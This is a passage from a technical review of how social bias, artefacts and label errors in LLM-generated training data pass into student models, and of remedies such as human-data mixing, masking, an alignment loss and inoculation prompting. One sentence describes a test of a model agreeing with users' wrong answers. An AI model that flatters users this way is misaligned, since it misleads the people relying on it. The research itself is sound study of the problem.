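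The sum is the class's total error rate, so the condition means that the right label must be more common than any single wrong one. Suppose 45% of a class's labels are right. If the errors split evenly between two wrong labels, the left side is 0.275 + 0.55 = 0.825, and the student can recover the right label. If one wrong label instead accounts for 50% of the labels and the other for 5%, accuracy is still 45%, but the left side is 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05, and the student can't recover it.

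For single labels, the right side of the condition is somewhat below 1, and this gap is the theoretical advantage of lists. The formula implies that the gap shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, unless the developer also weakens regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The proof treats the generator as an ordinary classifier and all texts in a class as equally similar, so it doesn't cover a dialect whose posts the generator mislabels more often. In a task with two labels, a list of both gives the student no information.

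Xia and colleagues warn that lists may amplify unfair labels. They saw no sign of this, but their experiments measured accuracy, not fairness. They recommend correcting biased labels first, which requires developers to find them.

### Mixing in human data

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced human training examples with ones written by GPT-3.5 while keeping the total number fixed. They used four fact-verification datasets, where a model decides whether a text supports a claim, and four question-answering datasets. The table shows the word overlap between answers from the student model, Llama-3-8B, and the human reference answers.

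| Dataset | 0% generated | 90% generated | 100% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 64.0 | 60.8 | 26.6 |
| FairytaleQA | 55.3 | 54.2 | 49.5 |
| QAConv | 51.6 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| ROPES | 72.7 | 73.0 | 64.9 |

Most of the loss came from replacing the last 10% of human examples with generated ones, and the fact-verification datasets showed the same pattern. A few human examples prevented much of this loss. In sets of 5,000 question-answering examples, replacing 125 generated ones with human ones raised the score in all 12 runs, by 2.5 to 32 points.

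Part of that gain may have come from the student learning the answer format from a few human examples. The test answers came from the same human datasets as the 125 examples, and GPT-3.5's answers were longer and copied more from the source text. Training was also unstable on CoQA, where 125 human examples beat 250 in two of three runs. The reported learning rate for question answering was a thousand times the rate for fact verification, which might explain some of the sharpest drops.

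The study's setup also favors generated data. When GPT-3.5 wasn't told which label to use, about 90% of the claims it wrote were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the human datasets. Ashok and May corrected this by telling it which label each claim should have. They had therefore already removed the most obvious bias from the generated data when they found only small losses from replacing up to 90% of the human data with it.

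A 90% share of generated data is therefore unsafe if the generator is biased. In the earlier example of a generator that mislabels 80% of one subgroup's inoffensive posts, the student's top label for those posts becomes wrong once generated data exceeds 62.5% of the mix. At 90%, 72% of those posts have the wrong label. If they are a tenth of the dataset, these errors make up only 7.2% of all labels, and overall accuracy might fall very little. A random sample of 125 human examples would include only about 12 of the affected posts. Human labels would help more if the developer chose posts from that subgroup, but the developer would need to know which subgroup is affected.

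Later work gives no general threshold. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, found that performance already fell with 10% generated data and kept falling as the share rose. They measured how well student models predicted human answers word by word, which penalises differences in style that an accuracy score would ignore. When they instead added generated examples to about 2,000 human ones, question answering improved, at least until generated data dominated, but story completion got worse. The generated stories differed much more from the human ones than the generated questions did.

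The amount of human data available also matters. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a multilingual study, generated and human examples worked about equally well up to 100 examples. After that, gains from generated examples stalled, and at 400 the gap reached 10% for languages with little or moderate training data. *RadAnnotate* (2026) reports that adding 30% generated data to human-labelled radiology reports slightly lowered scores for three of four label types. Human data isn't always better, though. In *MolmoWeb* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, human demonstrations brought small and inconsistent gains, and the agent learned more from generated demonstrations of the same tasks.

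Comparing equal numbers of examples also ignores a large difference in price. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human comparison of two answers costs $1.30 and a generated one costs one to two cents. They trained three models on such comparisons, and generated data matched or beat human data for helpfulness at every shared budget up to $1,000. Splitting $13,000 between the two rarely helped. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarisation, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons with reference summaries, below the best results for human data alone (59%) and generated data alone (72%). Roughly 40% to 87% of the examples in their mixtures were generated, so they did not test the last few percent, where Ashok and May saw the sharpest change.

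Training on a small human dataset alone can even make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate on summarisation fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human examples, and recovered only with about 6,000. The result with 125 examples is consistent with this, because those were added to thousands of generated ones. However, a model judged the win rates, and it may have favoured text like its own. More importantly, none of these mixing experiments measured social bias.

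### Changing how the student trains

Li and colleagues, who traced gender and cultural bias from Llama's texts into its later advice, tested three changes to training:

- **A warning prefix.** Each generated text starts with a sentence such as "The following text may contain bias."
- **Masked group words.** A placeholder replaces names and words such as "Arabic", and "they" replaces "he" and "she".
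- **An alignment loss.** An extra penalty pushes the student to represent generated and human texts alike.

The student turns each prompt and its answer into an embedding, taken from the model's last hidden layer. With *m*ₒ for the average embedding of the human data and *m*ₐ for that of the generated data, the penalty is the squared distance between the two averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\lVert m_o-m_a\rVert^2$$

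The researchers add this to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The table shows what helped on each task, where γ is again the generated share of the training data. Contrastive prompts asked Llama to compare two people, contextual prompts described one person, and explicit prompts stated the person's group.

| Task | Warning | Masking | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming women's professions | Best overall, but weaker at γ = 5% for some prompts | Weakest | Strong for contrastive explicit prompts at every γ |
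| Salary advice | Helped at every γ for three types of prompt | Weak, especially at high γ | Best, but fell short at 50% for some prompts |
| Hiring advice | Modest help at 5% | Some help at 5% | Best, mainly at 5% to 20% |
| Detecting cultural bias | Some help with contextual explicit prompts | Slight help with contrastive explicit prompts | Helped with contrastive explicit prompts |
| Writing stories | Helped only with contrastive explicit prompts | Some help at 5% to 10% | Slight help with intersectional prompts |

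No method worked everywhere, and the evidence for each is weak. The reported *p*-values are 0.036 for the warning, 0.049 for masking and 0.022 for the alignment loss, and none would pass a standard correction for testing three methods. The gender tests also focused on the prompt types that had done the most damage. Some of those probably looked bad partly by chance and would have improved on a second run without any remedy.

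Masking removes gendered words such as "she" from a biography, but the biography may still describe a woman's career differently from a man's. With GPT-4o-mini, generated data had lowered men's salaries and hiring rates. Masking raised both, but a gap between men and women remained.

Matching the average embeddings of the generated and human data may not remove a bias, because opposite errors cancel out in an average. Suppose one dimension of the embedding tracks how senior a person sounds. In the human data, men and women both average 5. In the generated data, men average 7 and women 3, with equal numbers of each. Both datasets average 5, so the penalty for a mismatch is zero despite the 4-point gap between men and women in the generated data. Matching the averages separately for men and women would expose the gap, but the developer would need to know that gender was the problem. The student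 model can also lower the penalty by changing how it represents the texts without changing what it writes.

*Inoculation prompting* is similar to the warning but more specific, and has better evidence behind it. The training prompt explicitly asks for the flaw that the answers contain, and the developer leaves that request out when using the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on a planted artefact. They trained Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews selected so that those mentioning ambience always had high ratings and all others had low ones, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. In the best case, telling the model during training to rate ambience reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the artefact.

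Instructing the student to show a flaw during training may reduce how much of it the student learns, because supervised fine-tuning pushes a token's probability up less when the student already expects that token. If the instruction raises a flawed token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the weight of that push falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose a similar explanation in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In their toy example, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capitals. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" still answered in English once the instruction was removed, but in capitals. They also report that the method reduced the transmission of traits through subliminal learning.

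The instruction has to name the right flaw. The method worked much worse when Wichers and colleagues mentioned food or shoe size instead of ambience. In a test of whether a model agrees with users' wrong answers, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" also made the instruction far less effective. These experiments used flaws that the researchers had planted or concentrated, so it is unclear how well an instruction would work on a generator's milder habits.

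### Which remedy suits which bias

The table compares the remedies for the three kinds of annotation bias. "Probably" marks an inference from how the method works.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Artefacts | Label errors | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active inheritance | A score for single answers | Increased variety of wording | Probably needs a way to check answers | Cut toxicity; probably misses skews across answers |
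| Lists of labels | A fixed set of labels | Probably no effect | Helped with scattered errors | Probably keeps consistent ones |
| Human data | Examples of the affected kind | Probably dilutes them | Probably corrects them if the human share is large enough | Probably dilutes it |
| Naming the flaw in the prompt | The exact flaw | Worked on a planted one | Probably only if the errors follow a describable rule | Cut toxicity |
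| Masking | A list of words | Probably removes listed words only | Probably no effect | Weak |
| Alignment loss | Human data and access to the student's internals | Probably reduces average differences in style | Probably weak | Mixed |

The alignment loss is a poor choice for label errors because a wrong label changes very little of the text. It did little when Li and colleagues applied it to cultural survey questions that both Llama and people had answered. Residual-as-Teacher, in which the generator estimates the student's errors, targets wrong labels more directly but needs some correct labels.

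Artefacts are the easiest inherited biases to correct once found. A classifier that sees only part of the input can reveal the telltale words, and the developer can then vary the prompts, favour examples without those words, or name the pattern during training. Using several generators may help less than expected, because models from different companies share many cues.

For social bias, restarting from human data in each round isn't a dependable substitute for keeping human data in the training data. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, restarts lowered the peak gap between men and women when the generator continued human-written openings, but the peak was slightly higher with restarts when the generator wrote whole biographies.
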